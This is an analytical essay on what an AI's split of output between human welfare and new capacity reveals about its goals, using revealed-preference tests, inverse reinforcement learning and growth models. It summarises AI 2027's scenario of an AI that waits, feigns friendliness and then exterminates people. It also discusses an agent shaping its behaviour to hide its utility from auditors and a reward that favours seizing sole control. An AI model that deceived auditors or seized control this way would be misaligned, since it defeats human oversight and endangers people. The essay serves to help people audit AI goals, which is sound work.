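# What an AI's Spending Reveals About Its Goals

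## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI-run economy is one in which AI systems decide how to use most of the output, whoever formally owns it. No such economy exists yet. People living in one would receive some of its products, such as food, housing and medicine, and would see the rest go into factories, robots, chips and power plants. They would have good reason to ask whether they could infer anything about the AI's goals from that division.

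Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described such an economy in a story about the arrival of AI far more capable than people. In the "race" ending, one of two, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, centrally planned by AI. The zones use some of their new capacity to make consumer goods and weapons, and most of it to build more capacity. By the end of the year they produce a million robots a month. The authors guess that the zones would double in size in about a year on their own, and faster with trade. In 2029 most people have no real work and live on a lavish basic income. Poverty is over, most diseases have cures, and people trust the AI more with each week that passes without disaster. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone because people have become an obstacle to its expansion.

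This is fiction written as a forecast. The authors aimed at predictive accuracy and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, but admit that much of the result is guesswork. They have since checked some of it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable AI progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But by November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had used estimates from the evaluation group METR to calculate that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. These checks all concern the pace of progress, so the passage about the zones is still a guess about how a certain kind of AI would behave. It is useful here because the authors also state what that AI wants, which nobody watching a real one would know.

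The scenario gives no figures for the split, so the ones here are made up. Of 100 units of net output, 3 go to people and 97 go to new capacity. This example ledger leaves out weapons to keep the arithmetic simple. The two hypotheses are that the AI is caring, meaning that human welfare is one of the things it wants for their own sake, and that it is indifferent, meaning that human welfare is not one of them. How far should someone who has seen only the ledger move towards either hypothesis?

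### What the ledger counts

Net output is what an economy produces in a period after replacing worn-out equipment. If the AI's factories produce 120 units of finished goods in a year and 20 of those replace robots and power plants that have broken down, net output is 100. Counting the other 20 as expansion would overstate the AI's preference for growth, since those units only keep capacity where it was.

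Materials used up along the way drop out as well. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, writes this down for an economy with no human workers or managers. For each commodity *i*, the net rate of production is

x_i = Endow_i + Σ_k z_k (Out_{k,i} − In_{k,i})

where Endow_i is the natural supply, z_k is the rate at which process *k* runs, and Out and In are the amounts that the process makes and uses up at a unit rate. If every engine ends up inside a car, the net production of engines is zero and only the cars count.

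The human share is the fraction of net output that goes to people's consumption and welfare, here 3%. Consumption means goods and services that people use for their own benefit, such as meals, homes and medical treatment. Reinvestment is output that goes into building more productive capacity. The boundary between the two can be unclear, since a new power plant may light homes or run a chip factory. A single year's reinvestment figure also doesn't show who eventually benefits, because anywhere from none to all of the 97 units might become hospitals and houses ten years later.

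McAllester's model also shows how machinery can be highly valued in an economy even when it isn't part of the economy's objective. The objective in the model is human consumption, weighted by market price. Engines that no consumer can buy have a market price of zero, but the solution assigns them a "shadow price" based entirely on what they contribute to goods that consumers do buy. The model is static, so it covers this year's engines but not the next decade's factories. The same reasoning still applies over time, because a planner who cares only about consumption in ten years has a reason to value factories now.

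### Final and instrumental goals

Philosophers have more general terms for the same idea. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and that very different final goals would still lead to many of the same instrumental ones. His example is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would want computers, the energy to run them and the means of making more, but only because they help it calculate. Bostrom lists acquiring resources among the instrumental goals that most capable agents would share. He points out that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have reasons to gather resources from far beyond it, for instance to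 build better defences.

So the 97 units are consistent with several different agents. A caring AI might be building now in order to give people more later. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI might be building computers. Another AI might have growth itself as a final goal. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest this could happen if training rewards a model for gathering resources as a means to its tasks, and the model gradually comes to gather them for their own sake. The AIs in their race ending descend from a model roughly like that, which aims to keep doing research, keep gaining influence and avoid being shut down.

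The 3 units are just as ambiguous. Bostrom allows that an AI whose only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi might find that promoting human welfare was, for the time being, the best way to do so, but that its conduct would change as soon as its situation did. Spending on either line of the ledger can therefore serve a final or an instrumental goal, so the two lines don't reliably separate what the AI does for us from what it does for itself.

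One way around the difficulty is to define an AI's goals by how it spends its resources. Lo and Zhao (2026) come close to this in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, an aligned AI instance gives up some of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself. By that standard, an AI that gives up the 3 units is at least partly aligned, whatever its reason. The definition suits their purpose of finding out which behaviour natural selection would favour among competing AI systems, and their model does not assume that any of these systems think about human welfare. But the definition cannot be used to find out why the AI gives up the units, because it treats giving them up and being aligned as the same thing.

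### When an observation counts as evidence

If both kinds of AI could produce the ledger, we have to compare how likely each is to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* gives the standard rule, the law of likelihood. An observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the support is.

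Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance the AI is caring and an 80% chance it is indifferent, and that nine in ten AIs of either kind would put 97 units into new capacity at this stage of growth. Out of 100 possible AIs, the observer should expect 18 that are caring and build this much (20 × 0.9), and 72 that are indifferent and build this much (80 × 0.9). After seeing the ledger, the observer knows the AI is one of those 90. The chance that it is caring is 18 in 90, which is still 20%, because the likelihood ratio is 1.

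The result would be the same if only one in a hundred AIs of each kind behaved this way. The observer would be astonished but no better able to tell which kind of AI it was. A split of 3 to 97 looks alarming mostly because it differs so much from how people divide their own output, but the comparison that matters is between a caring AI and an indifferent one. For the alarm to be justified, caring AIs would have to be noticeably less likely than indifferent ones to build on this scale. If only three in ten caring AIs would do it, the 18 falls to 6, the ratio is 3 to 1 in favour of indifference, and the chance that the AI is caring drops to about 8%. The conclusion therefore depends on how likely a caring AI is to spend this way, which the ledger does not show.

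The other ending of *AI 2027* weakly supports a ratio near 1. In it, the American developers slow down and build an AI, Safer-4, that has the goals they intended. Its zones also devote most of their new robots to factories and construction sites, and many of the rest to war. The paragraph on the wider economy, which describes contented unemployed people and generous politicians, is almost word for word the one in the race ending. A resident who saw only the production figures would struggle to tell which story they were in. The support is weak because the same five people wrote both endings and an arms race drives the building in each. But they believed that the AI's goals decided whether humanity survived, and they still gave the two economies the same priorities in 2028.

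The same test applies to good news. In the race ending, the AI waits until it is sure of winning, so a quiet week is nearly as probable as it would be with a friendly AI. People grow more confident with every quiet week, but each one justifies only a small increase in confidence at most, because it rules out only the indifferent AIs that would have struck early.

The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the law of likelihood in 1965 but later objected that a given likelihood ratio need not mean the same strength of evidence in different applications. Vieland (2016), who recounts this objection in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, thinks proper calibration can fix the problem. Until someone does that for evidence about AI, we can't safely treat a ratio of 3 from a laboratory experiment as equivalent to a ratio of 3 from national accounts. The objection doesn't affect a ratio of 1, which favours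 neither side.

### Goals, welfare and control

Arguments about an AI's spending often conflate three questions: what the AI wants, whether people fare well, and whether people could change the allocation if they disliked it. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

Welfare depends on the amount people receive, but the human share measures only a proportion. Suppose an economy starts at 100 units a year and doubles every year, as the zones in *AI 2027* roughly do, while people's share stays at 3%. After five years they receive 96 units a year. Suppose a second economy starts at the same size, gives people 60%, and doubles every twenty years, the scenario's figure for the modern human economy. After five years its people receive about 71 units a year. But in the first year, people in the low-share economy had only a twentieth of what the others had, which might have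 killed many of them. A low share can therefore accompany either rapidly rising living standards or famine, depending on the size of the economy and when the 3% share begins.

Totals also don't show who gets what. Fortune (2026) reported on an essay by the newsletter Citrini Research that warned of "ghost GDP", output that enriches the owners of computing power and never circulates among ordinary consumers. This worry is about welfare, and it would apply even if the AI had no goals of its own and simply did what its owners told it. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up to its forecast *AI 2027*, recommends a course of action instead and includes a dividend for every citizen. In its economic model, world output and the average person's real wealth both grow about 200-fold during the 2030s.

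Control depends on what would happen if people tried to change the figures, such as whether they would get 30 units instead of 3 if they asked. The ledger doesn't record this. An AI could give people 90 of every 100 units but keep sole command of the power plants and the weapons, so that people would be rich but have no say. The race ending comes close to this. In it, people receive the luxurious basic income after December 2027, which is probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. People could also lose control of an economy without any AI seizing it, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues.

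Which people control the AI also matters. In the slowdown ending, the AI has the goals its makers intended and ordinary people live well, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials has the power to direct it. That arrangement would reassure someone who asked only about the AI's goals, but might not reassure a citizen who wanted resources allocated differently.

Few works address what an AI's spending reveals about its goals, and the closest ones mostly reason from goals to spending. McAllester begins with a purpose and asks which production plan serves it. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect growth, assumes preferences and simulates the resulting consumption and investment. Inferring goals from spending means drawing on economists who infer preferences from purchases, growth theorists who calculate how much a patient planner would save, and researchers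 who give AI models money and record what they do with it. The study of governments and companies can also help, since outsiders have been trying to infer their intentions from their budgets for much longer.

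## What spending choices can reveal in theory

Economists can see what shoppers buy and at what prices, but not how much shoppers want what they buy. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed working from the purchases alone, an approach economists call revealed preference. Someone who buys one basket of goods when another was within their budget reveals a preference for the basket they bought. This approach suits the study of an AI because it doesn't rely on the AI's own account of its motives.

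Samuelson compared baskets in pairs. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found a way to test any finite list of purchases. In 1982 Hal Varian put Afriat's condition into the form economists now use, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

### GARP and Afriat's theorem

For each purchase *t* on a list, let p_t stand for the prices, x_t for the basket and p_t·x_t for its cost, which was the agent's whole budget. Another basket on the list, x_s, was affordable at the time if

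p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t

By buying x_t anyway, the agent revealed that it likes x_t at least as much as x_s. These comparisons join into chains. An agent that chose x_1 over x_2, and x_2 over x_3, has revealed that it likes x_1 at least as much as x_3, even if it never faced that choice. Write x_t R x_s when such a comparison exists, directly or through a chain. GARP is the requirement that

if x_t R x_s, then p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s

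An agent that likes bundle x_t at least as much as x_s should never buy x_s when x_t is strictly cheaper, because it could have bought x_t and something more. With more than two goods, comparing choices in pairs can miss inconsistencies. Over three years, an AI dividing output between welfare, capacity and defence could choose as if it preferred the first year's bundle to the second's, the second's to the third's, and the third's to the first's, even though no two of the years conflict.

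The economist Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using Afriat's theorem to check AI systems. Under the theorem, the following conditions are equivalent, so a list of purchases that meets one of them meets them all:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u_t and λ_t, with every λ_t above zero, such that u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of purchases.
- There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function for which each basket was the best the agent could afford. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units never become more valuable as they pile up.)

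The number u_t is the utility of basket *t*, and λ_t is the value of one more unit of budget when the agent bought it. The inequality means that any basket better than x_t must have cost more, and by enough to account for the difference. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, shows how to build a utility function from these numbers:

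U(x) = min over t of {u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t)}

The theorem excludes agents that are indifferent to everything, since they could buy anything at all without contradicting themselves.

An AI that passes the test has behaved as if it had a stable objective, but many different objectives fit the same purchases. Andrews warns that the objective could still be terrible. Krishnamurthy notes that no finite set of purchases can reveal a discontinuity in the agent's utility. If an AI's concern for people would vanish once its capacity exceeded some threshold, its purchases before then could look the same as those of an AI whose concern would never change.

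### An AI that fails the test

Suppose an AI has a budget of 10 to spend on units of human welfare and units of productive capacity. When welfare costs 1 and capacity costs 2, it buys 2 units of welfare and 4 of capacity. When the prices swap, it buys 4 units of welfare and 2 of capacity. In both cases it buys more of the more expensive good.

| Prices of welfare and capacity | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | AI buys |
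|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| 2 and 1 | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

At prices (1, 2), the AI bought (2, 4) even though (4, 2) would have left 2 units of its budget unspent, so it must strictly prefer (2, 4). Its choice at prices (2, 1) implies the opposite preference. Afriat's inequalities lead to the same contradiction. Let u_1 be the utility of (2, 4) and u_2 the utility of (4, 2). The purchase at prices (1, 2) requires u_2 − u_1 ≤ −2λ_1, and the purchase at prices (2, 1) requires u_1 − u_2 ≤ −2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

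No stable objective over these two goods fits both purchases, but the AI may not be confused. An epidemic might have struck between the purchases, and an objective that took it into account could fit both. Or several AI systems might share the budget, and their combined purchases could be inconsistent even if each system's own choices are consistent. Similarly, Andrews suggests keeping a language model in a single role throughout a test, because its choices as a grocery shopper shouldn't be expected to match its choices as a fund manager.

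Afriat introduced an efficiency index to measure how badly a set of choices fails. Another basket counts as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of the budget, and the index is the upper limit of the values of *e* at which the contradictions disappear. At *e* = 0.9, the AI above has an effective budget of 9 and the rejected baskets cost 8, so the contradiction remains. At *e* = 0.8, the effective budget is 8 and neither rejected basket is strictly cheaper, so the contradiction disappears and the index is 0.8. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) shows how to calculate the index exactly from cost ratios, which here are both 8/10, and uses one minus the index, here 0.2, as the measure of failure.

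Roughly speaking, the AI's choices would make sense for an agent with a stable objective that wastes up to a fifth of its budget. Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from the AI. A trader could buy (4, 2) for 8 when the AI would pay 10 for (2, 4), then do the reverse after the prices swapped. The possible gain is 4 on 20 units of spending.

A known flaw of the index is that it can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP. Suppose an agent buys (5, 5) at prices (1, 1), and then (8, 2) at prices (2, 1). At the first prices, both baskets cost 10, which is an exact tie. At the second prices, the agent spent 18 when (5, 5) would have cost 15. These choices violate GARP, but lowering *e* even slightly below 1 breaks the tie and removes the violation, so the index is still 1. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids the problem, because exact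 ties then have probability zero.

### Why one ledger tests nothing

The example ledger records a single purchase at a single set of prices. GARP compares purchases with one another, so a single purchase always passes. A ledger with 97 units for people and 3 for capacity would also pass.

Three different AIs could have produced the same ledger but would respond differently to a price change. Suppose welfare and capacity cost the same at first, and then welfare becomes half as expensive while the budget stays at 100. An AI that always spends 3% of its budget on people would now give them 6 units of welfare. An AI with a quota of 3 units would still give them 3 and spend the savings on capacity. An AI that regarded a unit of welfare and a unit of capacity as interchangeable would now give them 200, although it might have given them 3 at the old prices because every division was equally good.

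More years of accounts don't necessarily help. Suppose output doubles every year while relative prices stay the same. Next year's basket costs twice this year's budget, so the AI couldn't have bought it this year, and buying it next year doesn't contradict this year's choice. A violation requires a cycle of choices, so the AI must have been able to afford some later basket in an earlier year. In a fast-growing economy, that happens only if relative prices change enough to outweigh the growth. With steady relative prices, even a century of accounts would show no violation, whatever the AI bought.

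An auditor therefore needs to see the AI choose under changed prices, preferably with a budget of similar size. The relevant price is how much capacity the AI must give up to provide one more unit of welfare. Official prices may not reflect this trade-off if the AI sets them. A crop failure or a new medical technology would change the trade-off, and outsiders who still controlled a mine could change it deliberately by halving the price of steel used for housing.

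Krishnamurthy studies a case in which the observer gets no cooperation. An enemy radar adapts its signal to the aircraft it is tracking. The aircraft's manoeuvres serve as prices and the radar's responses as purchases, so the aircraft can vary its manoeuvres and check the responses for GARP violations. Krishnamurthy also considers how a radar might respond to hide its utility, which an AI that knew about the audit could also do. With language models, researchers can set the prices directly, as Chen and colleagues did in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023).

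### Why a budget share is not a utility weight

It is tempting to read the example ledger as an AI that cares 3% about people. But how much an agent spends on a good depends both on how much the good counts in its objective and on how easily other goods can take its place. A standard utility function that separates the two is

U = [a h^ρ + (1 − a) k^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where *h* is human welfare, *k* is capacity and *a* is the utility weight on people. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily the agent swaps one good for the other when their relative price changes.

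At the best division of the budget, the last unit spent on people must add as much utility as the last unit spent on capacity. Otherwise the AI could do better by moving money across. After cancelling what the two sides have in common, this gives

a h^(ρ−1) / p_h = (1 − a) k^(ρ−1) / p_k

Since ρ − 1 equals −1/σ, rearranging gives the ratio of the quantities:

h/k = [(a / (1 − a)) × (p_k / p_h)]^σ

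With equal prices the price ratio is 1, and the human share of the budget is

share = a^σ / (a^σ + (1 − a)^σ)

If the weight on people is 1%, their share of the budget ranges from about 9% to zero in these examples, depending on σ. With that weight, a/(1 − a) is 1/99. If σ is 0.5, the ratio of welfare to capacity is the square root of 1/99, about 0.1005, and people's share is 0.1005/1.1005, or about 9%. If σ is 1, the share equals the weight, 1%. If σ is 2, the ratio is 1/9,801 and the share is about 0.01%. With perfect substitutes, the utility function is 0.01h + 0.99k, so each unit spent on capacity adds 99 times as much utility as a unit spent on people, and people get nothing.

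The formula also gives the weight implied by a spending share. The table shows the weight that would produce the example ledger's 3% share at equal prices, and how that share would change if the price of welfare halved.

| Elasticity of substitution | Human share with a 1% weight | Weight behind a 3% share | That 3% share after welfare halves in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
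| 1 | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 15% | 5.8% |
| Perfect substitutes | 0% | 50% | 100% |

A goal that gets 3% of spending could thus have a weight of 0.1% or 50%. Writers on AI disagree about what we can infer from very small shares, but they can't settle the disagreement by assuming that the share equals the weight.

The last column suggests a way to find out. If the share falls when welfare becomes cheaper, the elasticity is below 1 and the weight is lower than the share suggests. If the share rises, the elasticity is above 1 and the weight is higher than the share suggests. In this model, two ledgers at different relative prices are enough to solve for the elasticity and the weight. Checking the model against real data would take more ledgers, since the elasticity might change as people became richer.

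Even a correct estimate of *a* could be misread. Its size depends on the units, which here are amounts of welfare and capacity that cost the same. The weight on capacity also includes the value the AI places on later uses of that capacity, so some of its concern for people may appear in the formula as concern for factories. Separating the two would require analyzing the AI's choices over time.

### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

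Computer scientists ask a similar question about agents that act over many steps. They describe such an agent by its policy, a rule for what to do in each state of the world, and by a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start from the policy and try to recover the reward function. They usually assume that some objective fits the agent's behavior, whereas a GARP test checks whether any does.

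Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit a given policy when the agent acts optimally. Write R for the list of rewards in each state, P_π for the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, P_a for those probabilities under some other action *a*, and γ for the discount factor, which sets how much reward one step later counts compared with reward now. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

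(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The condition requires that switching to another action for one step never increases this total. A reward of zero everywhere always meets the condition, because no action then does better than any other. Because the condition is linear in the reward, the sum of any two rewards that meet it also meets it. So if the AI's behaviour is consistent with a desire for human welfare and also with a desire for capacity, it is consistent with every mixture of the two.

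Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward that made the observed policy stand out most clearly from the alternatives. That gives a single reward, but an AI's designers or its training could have given it any of the others that fit the same policy.

Seeing the same agent in several environments is a better remedy. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate harmless ambiguity from the kind that matters. Some ambiguity is harmless because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change behaviour in any environment. But two rewards can also lead to the same actions in one environment and different actions in another, so it matters which one the agent has. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to recover the reward,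 except for its scale and any constant added to it. A reward of zero everywhere still fits the agent's behaviour, however many environments the observer tries. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally and keeps the same reward throughout. It also assumes the observer has far more control than anyone would have over a national economy, although Amin and Singh do show how to choose well from a limited list of environments.

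Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reached a similar result for agents that randomise, choosing better actions more often but not always the best one. Such an agent's reward can be recovered up to a constant by observing how it acts on that reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. An auditor can hardly change an AI's discount factor, which reflects its patience, but an AI that ran two economic zones with different resources would provide two environments, as long as it had the same goals in both.

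### What stays hidden even with unlimited data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about a reward remains when an observer has unlimited data from a single environment. The paper calls a reward "partially identifiable" when the data narrow it down only to a set of possible rewards.

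One source of ambiguity is called potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, such as the amount of capacity in existence, and change the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole history, the amount added at the end of each step cancels the amount subtracted at the start of the next. Only −Φ at the starting point remains, and the agent can't change that. (In an economy that grows forever, this also requires the discounted value of capacity to shrink towards zero.) So a reward based only on human welfare and a reward with explicit terms for capacity can produce the same behaviour. Both rank whole histories in the same way, which limits how much the difference between them matters. But finding capacity in an AI's inferred reward function would not show that the AI wants capacity for its own sake.

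*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on potential shaping to settings with continuous quantities, and adds that rewards for events that never happen are unconstrained. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that researchers usually remove the ambiguity with a normalisation, such as setting the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. In an AI-run economy, this would mean assuming in advance that the AI places no value on some use of output, such as leaving it in a warehouse.

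Skalse and colleagues describe another ambiguity, which is more worrying for anyone judging an AI. An agent chooses between actions by their average reward over the possible outcomes, so reward functions that give the same averages lead to the same choice. Imagine that building a power grid is equally likely to end with people sharing control of it or with the AI in sole control. One reward function gives 1 point for either result. Another gives 2 points for sole control and none for shared control. The average is 1 in both cases, so the AI is equally keen to build. If it later learns how to guarantee sole control, only the second reward function gives it a reason to do so.

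Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever a new environment works differently from the old one, a reward function can fit all the old behaviour and still give any values at all in the new environment. The proof lets rewards depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself, which is how most people would describe caring about consequences. Data from several environments would help here too. An observer who saw the AI build both where shared control was likely and where it was rare could begin to tell the two reward functions apart.

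### When the agent's rationality is unknown

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It splits an agent into a reward function R and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever process turns the reward into a policy π, so p(R) = π, and the observer sees only π.

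Any reward R is then possible, because there is a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual response, preferring the explanation that the shortest computer program can describe, doesn't help. If a sensible planner with reward R explains the behaviour, so does a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward, paired with −R. Flipping both signs takes hardly any extra code, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. For example, an AI that gives people 3 units might care about people and plan well, or hate people and plan so badly that it helps them.

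The result also affects the likelihood ratio. To calculate how probable a ledger is if the AI is caring, an observer must average over the ways a caring AI might plan. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this probability is undefined until someone specifies how likely each way of planning is. Those likelihoods have to come from what they call normative assumptions, such as the assumption that the agent is roughly rational, because observing more behaviour cannot supply them.

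That assumption is easier to accept for an advanced AI than for humans, the case Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. People's willingness to pay for chocolate can depend on the last digits of their social security numbers. An AI that runs an economy well is unlikely to be trying to ruin it and failing. But an AI can be good at building factories without understanding human welfare well, so it could still spend too little on people by mistake. Its training records and internal workings also provide evidence beyond its behaviour, which might justify an assumption about the planner that the accounts alone could not.

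Even a slightly wrong assumption can matter. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate, although much behavioural research suggests that they don't. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

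### How far good assumptions can go

Economists and engineers still routinely infer preferences from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they share an identification problem. They also describe successes. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past variation in the tax gave little basis for predicting the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax, and used the estimates to simulate other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off while raising more revenue from cars. Google researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

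A few choices can be enough to predict an agent's other choices when the observer already knows a lot about the agent. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to make 13 choices between lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Given all 13 choices, the AI correctly predicted 74% of each person's later choices. Given the written instructions, it correctly predicted 71%, and it did as well with just two past choices. Two choices fit an enormous number of possible preferences, but the AI, a version of Claude, had learned from a vast amount of human writing which preferences people tend to have. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what AIs in charge of economies tend to want.

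One response is to aim for less than a full account of the AI's goals. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies an observer who acts first and watches how another agent responds. The observer's actions put that agent in a series of different environments. The observer settles for strategic identifiability, a weaker standard than recovering the exact reward. An auditor is in a similar position if the AI reacts to each new rule or price.

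Another approach is to ask what an AI will do in a new situation, whatever its goals are. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the AI is competent and that the observer can see how well each outcome serves its objective, but can't see the AI's model of the world. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. Two internal models match everything the observer has seen, but they favour different treatments once another drug holds the patients' blood pressure at a fixed level. They also prove that behaviour alone cannot show whether an AI believes its allocation of resources is fair.

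Their results do allow some firm predictions. If a new situation has come up often enough in the past, an observer may be able to rule out some actions because they are worse than an alternative in every model that fits the data. This requires the alternative's smallest possible advantage to be above zero, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the medical example, the smallest advantages are −0.4 and −0.8 for the two treatments, so the observer can't rule out either. As the past frequency of the new situation approaches zero, the formula of Bellot and colleagues gives −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can rule out nothing. For people living in an AI-run economy, the situation that matters most may be one in which they can no longer resist the AI, and no earlier spending record would include an example of it.

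## Why different goals lead to the same reinvestment

Since so many goals fit the same choices, it helps to start with a goal and calculate the spending it would lead to. Growth theorists have a standard model for this, in which a planner divides output between consumption now and investment that allows more consumption later. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) put an AI in the planner's place. They assume that the AI does all work better than people can and has taken over the main economic decisions, and they compare what happens to people depending on the AI's objective.

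### The same problem for meals and paperclips

Their aligned AI chooses how much people consume at each moment, Q_t, so as to

maximise ∫ e^(−dt) u(Q_t) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − Q_t − δK

The discount rate *d* measures how fast a benefit's value to the AI falls with delay. The function *u* turns consumption into utility, K is the stock of capital, Y is output, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Under the constraint, the AI uses whatever output people don't consume to replace worn-out equipment and then to add new capital.

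The misaligned AI solves the same problem for a different good. In the best-known example, Q_t stands for paperclips, and nothing else in the formula changes. If the two AIs have the same discount rate and the same *u*, and a unit of output can become either a meal or a box of paperclips, they will build the same number of factories every year and their economies will grow at the same rate. But the paperclip AI leaves people nothing to live on, and Growiec and Prettner put people's chance of survival at zero from the moment it takes over.

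### How much a planner consumes

To calculate a number from this formula, we need to know how output depends on capital. In today's economy, extra machines are of little use without people to run them. Growiec and Prettner show that once machines can do all the work, including the thinking, output becomes roughly proportional to capital, because computing power can grow much faster than a population. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that the ratio of output to capital is then the number of machines a machine can build per year.

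Let *r* be the net return, the output that each unit of capital yields in a year after subtracting wear, so a capital stock *K* has a net output of *rK*. A return of 70% would let an economy that reinvested nearly everything double in about a year, the pace of the economic zones in *AI 2027*.

Growiec and Prettner use a standard form for *u* in which one number, the curvature of utility (here called *c*), sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling consumption halves the value of another unit if *c* is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if *c* is 2.

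Now consider one unit that the AI could either consume today or leave in the factories for *t* years, where it would grow into e^(rt) units. At the best plan the AI can't gain by moving a unit from one date to the other, so

Q_0^(−c) = e^(−dt) × e^(rt) × Q_t^(−c)

The left side is the value of one more unit today. The right side is the value, seen from today, of the larger amount that the unit would become. Trammell and Korinek use the same condition for human investors. Solving it gives

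Q_t = Q_0 e^(gt), where g = (r − d)/c

so consumption grows at the rate *g*. Over the long run capital has to grow at the same rate, because otherwise the AI would either run out of capital or pile up capital that it never used. Capital grows by rK − Q each year, so rK − Q must equal gK. Dividing by net output, rK, gives

consumed share = 1 − g/r = 1 − (r − d)/(cr)

The table applies this with a return of 70% and a discount rate of 2%, starting from a net output of 100 units a year.

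| Curvature | Consumed share | Growth rate | Years until consumption passes 100 units | Consumption after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 68% | 5.2 | 2,570 |
| 1.5 | 35% | 45% | 2.3 | 3,280 |
| 2 | 51% | 34% | 2.0 | 1,540 |

The first row is the example ledger. An AI whose only final goal was human consumption, with *c* equal to 1, would give people about 3 units and put 97 into new capacity. Those 3 units would grow by a factor of 35 in a little over five years, exceeding the economy's entire initial output. People under this AI would start far poorer than people under the AI in the third row, but would overtake them after about eight and a half years.

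The result depends heavily on *c*. If *c* is 1, the consumed share is d/r, which runs from 0.3% to 7% across the discount rates that Growiec and Prettner consider (0.2% to 5%). If *c* is 2, the share never falls below half, however patient the AI is. If *c* is 0.7, a value they also consider, the formula gives a negative share because no best plan exists. Whatever the AI decided to consume this year, it could do better by waiting, but if it always waited, it would never give anyone anything.

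The high return also matters. At a return of 5%, closer to what human investors are used to, the same caring planner with *c* equal to 1 would consume 40% of net output. Growiec and Prettner's calculations mostly use slower growth than *AI 2027* does. At the 30% annual growth they emphasise, that planner would consume about 6%.

### What this does to the ledger

A caring AI could therefore choose to reinvest exactly 97 units, but in this model a human share of 3% requires a curvature of 1.03 or less, even if the AI doesn't discount the future at all. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, because most estimates from human behaviour lie there. An AI that had copied its attitude to consumption from typical people would give humans a third or a half of output, so the ledger would be strong evidence that such an AI was not in charge.

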